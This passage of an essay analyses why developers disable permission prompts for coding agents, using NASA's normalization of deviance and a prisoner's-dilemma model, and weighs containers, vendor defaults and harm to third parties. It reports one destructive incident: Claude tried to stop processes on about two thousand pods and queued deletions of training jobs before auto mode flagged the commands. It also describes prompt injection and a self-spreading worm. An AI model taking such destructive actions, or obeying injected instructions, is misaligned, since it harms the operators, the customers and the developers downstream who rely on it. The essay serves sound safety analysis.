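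Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. Engineers knew the seals had a problem and added heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but managers overruled them, and it was 36°F at liftoff.

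Vaughan found in the records that NASA had a clear procedure for its decisions and consistently followed it. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules.

Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* describes how engineers stopped seeing damage to the shuttle as a warning. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, they thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage seemed too unusual to happen again, and other damage became so common that they took it as a sign the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Schedules and budgets left no time to investigate a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials could have stopped the flights, but they relied on the project engineers' own assessments. After growing used to falling foam in the same way, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

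The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea of the normalization of deviance to companies that let a model take important actions because doing so worked last time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his warning that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

Willison's posts show the change in one person. In *Agentic Coding* (Willison, 2025), published in June, he wrote that he hadn't been "brave enough" to skip permissions and planned to start inside a Docker container. Six months later, in *2025* (Willison, 2025), he wrote that he skipped them "all the time", although he was deeply aware of the risks. He added that the problem was that it hadn't hurt him yet. Some of this work ran in containers or in the cloud, so the posts don't show how often he exposed his own laptop.

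An accident-free record is evidence, but only about common accidents. After 500 sessions without an accident, a developer can be about 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 in 167 per session. A risk just below that limit would still mean about three accidents in the next 500 sessions. The record is also very weak evidence about attacks that nobody has yet tried on the developer, and it becomes less relevant whenever they switch models or save a new key on the machine.

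NASA's staff believed they were following the rules. A developer who types a flag with "dangerously" in its name would find that hard to believe. The comparison fits allow rules for Python better, because the developer still sees prompts and may think they are being careful. Developers also have less evidence of harm than NASA's engineers, who could inspect the damage after each flight, because a stolen key may leave no trace that its owner would notice.

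The theory also has a weakness. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted in January 2026 that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year, but he admitted that he had been predicting a headline-grabbing attack every six months and none had happened. People who attribute every year without a major attack to luck need to say how many such years would change their minds.

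### Two developers and one bonus

Pressure to keep up matters most when an employer rewards people for beating their colleagues. Suppose Ana and Ben work on the same team, and each year a $10,000 bonus goes to whichever of them ships more. If they ship the same amount, they split it. Either can drop their checks by using bypass mode on an ordinary laptop, which has these effects:

- A developer who drops checks ships more than one who keeps them.
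- Dropping checks saves that developer time worth $1,000 a year.
- It also adds an average of $4,000 a year in accident losses that fall on that developer.

These numbers are invented. They give the following results, in thousands of dollars a year:

| | Ben keeps checks | Ben drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps checks | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 0, Ben 7 |
| Ana drops checks | Ana 7, Ben 0 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

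If Ben keeps his checks, Ana gets 7 by dropping hers (10 + 1 − 4) and 5 by keeping them. If Ben drops his, she gets 2 by dropping hers (5 + 1 − 4) and 0 by keeping them. Ana does better by dropping her checks in both cases, and the same is true for Ben. But if they both drop their checks, each gets 2 instead of 5, because they split the same bonus as before and have more accidents. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

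More generally, let `B` be the bonus, `S` the value of the time saved and `L` the loss from accidents:

```
one developer gains by dropping checks if   B/2 + S > L
both gain by dropping them together if      S > L
```

The dilemma exists when `L` lies between `S` and `B/2 + S`, which here means between $1,000 and $6,000.

In this model, Ana gains $2,000 by dropping her checks whether or not Ben has dropped his. Her incentive comes from how the employer pays the bonus, so "everyone else is doing it" isn't a reason to drop checks. Ben's choice would matter more if the employer raised everyone's target whenever the team sped up and dismissed people who missed it. Ana might then have to match him to keep her job.

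Real teams are larger, bonuses are rarely all or nothing, and dropping checks doesn't guarantee the highest output. Colleagues who trust each other might also agree to keep their checks. Some employers rank people by pull requests or tokens, but nobody in the cases described earlier dropped checks to win.

### What removes the dilemma

Cheap isolation changes the result most directly. Suppose Ana can also skip the prompts inside a container, and that using the container takes $1,500 of her time a year but reduces her accident losses to $500. She ships as much as she would in bypass mode on the bare laptop, but the risk costs her $2,000, including her time, instead of $4,000. The container is therefore the better choice whatever Ben does. If they both use containers, each gets 4. They would be slightly better off if they both kept the prompts, but while competition can still give them a reason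 to skip the prompts, it no longer gives them a reason to do so without isolation.

Isolation can be fairly easy to set up. The guide by paulgp gives a single command that starts the agent in a container and shares only the project folder and the folder with Claude's login. For Mac users who find Docker too much trouble, it recommends agent-safehouse, a free tool that blocks the agent's access to other projects and SSH keys when the user types `safehouse` before the usual command. Controlling network access takes more work. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, calls limits on files easy and limits on network access "really hard".

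The dilemma also disappears if people bear the full cost of the risks they take. Suppose accidents on an unprotected laptop cost $8,000 a year on average, half of which falls on the employer and its customers. If Ana had to pay the whole amount, she would keep her checks whatever Ben did. She would get 5 by keeping them and 3 by dropping them if Ben kept his, and 0 rather than −2 if he didn't.

But if she had to pay only $1,000 of the $8,000, even the container would not be worth it to her, because it takes $1,500 of her time. Isolation can be cheap for everyone combined but still cost the person who sets it up more than it saves them.

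Charging employees for accidents could lead them to hide mistakes, so an employer might do better to block bypass mode outside containers. Vaughan similarly concludes from NASA that organisations should correct the conditions that cause accidents, not just look for someone to blame.

Paying people for the quality of their own work removes the contest. If Ana and Ben each earn $5,000 for software that works reliably, regardless of what the other does, dropping checks leaves each of them with $2,000 instead of $5,000. If the time saved were worth more than the accidents cost, though, dropping checks would make sense for both of them even without competition.

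### Harm to people who didn't choose the risk

A developer can decide to risk their own files, but much of the damage can fall on other people. The loss of PocketOS's database, for example, also hurt the rental companies and their customers. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to stop processes on about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

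Pressure to keep up is a poor justification for this kind of risk. A freelancer who would lose a client by working slowly has a reason to risk her own laptop, but that doesn't justify putting the client's customers at risk, since they get little of the benefit and don't know about the danger. An employer can accept some risk on the company's behalf, as the health company Garner Health did when it used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An employee who quietly turns on bypass mode accepts risk for the company without the authority to do so.

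Isolation often protects the developer better than it protects outsiders. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines. The agents didn't attack AISI's other systems, but their open internet connection let them reach outsiders. Protecting outsiders also requires limits on the agents' network access.

Someone may also need to check the code. In *Living Dangerously with Claude*, a Hacker News discussion of Willison's talk, the commenter matthewdgreen pointed out that code from a hijacked agent will eventually leave the sandbox and run somewhere else. Another commenter replied that this was beside the point, because the talk was about making it safe to skip permissions. Both are right. A sandbox controls only what the agent does while it works, but permission prompts wouldn't reliably catch a subtle flaw in its code either.

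Willison worries most about a worm, a prompt injection that copies itself into every software package an infected developer can publish. If one developer skips isolation, the worm could spread to thousands of people who had been careful about their own agents.

### Perhaps the prompts are just annoying

A simpler explanation for why people drop checks is that approval prompts interrupt them. In his October 2025 talk, Willison said that Claude Code without those prompts feels like "a completely different product". He described three projects from the previous 48 hours. One took Claude 40 minutes and three more messages from him, and he had breakfast in the meantime. He did all three out of curiosity; none was a priority, and nobody was competing with him to finish them.

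In *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, another developer, simplythought, kept asking, "Why am I the limiting factor here?" They were comparing themselves with the agent, not with other developers. They stopped reviewing code after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, then turned off permission prompts after Opus 4.6, using a separate user account for the work.

OpenAI's engineers blame interruptions too. In a section headed "Approval friction harms security", Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch to Full Access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. The default restrictions also often made long background sessions impossible.

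In the model's terms, these developers have no bonus to win, but they save enough time to think the risk worthwhile. Pressure can also make friction worse, since waiting for a prompt is more irritating when a colleague seems to be getting ahead. Willison first considered skipping permissions after hearing another developer, Armin Ronacher, say how much more productive it made him, though he may have been learning from a peer rather than feeling pressure to keep up.

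Comparing hobbyists who work alone with employees whose managers rank them by output could show whether interruptions or pressure is the main reason developers use bypass mode. Ranked employees would use it more for similar work if pressure were the main cause, while both groups would use it about equally often if interruptions were. For now, interruptions have better support as the explanation, because developers name them as their reason for changing permission settings. But interruptions only justify fewer prompts, and a container or a key with narrower permissions can limit an agent's access without prompting the developer.

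### Vendors compete over defaults

Vendors are also under pressure to keep up with each other. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex a month after Anthropic launched auto mode, and both companies advertise the time these modes save. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

Anthropic says that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25 percent more pull requests. These users may already have been more productive, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. When Anthropic announced the new default in August, it also stopped charging subscribers on most plans for the classifier's extra tokens, so the safer alternative to bypass mode no longer cost them more.

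In the same announcement, Anthropic compared Claude Code's resistance to attack with Codex's, which suggests that it thinks safety helps sell agents. But vendors are more likely to publish comparisons they win.

OpenAI has kept firmer limits beneath its automated reviewer through Codex's default sandbox, which usually confines the agent to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The blogger Daniel Vaughan (not the sociologist) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) that OpenAI removed the `--full-auto` shortcut in the summer and kept the sandbox as the default. Users can still choose unrestricted access. In *running codex safely*, an account of its own use of the agent, OpenAI says that Codex should be productive "inside a bounded environment", much as the LessWrong author recommends.

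Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default, and OpenClaw has neither a sandbox nor approval prompts by default. Competition hasn't produced a common standard, and the timing of the vendors' changes doesn't prove that competition caused them. Better models and complaints about prompts could have led both companies to make similar changes.

Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards more autonomy with added automated checks, which is probably safer for people who used to approve everything by reflex. Competition is likely to reward the autonomy more reliably than the safety, because users notice when an agent stops asking questions but rarely notice when a better default prevents an accident. Independent tests of the products at their default settings would help buyers compare their safety.
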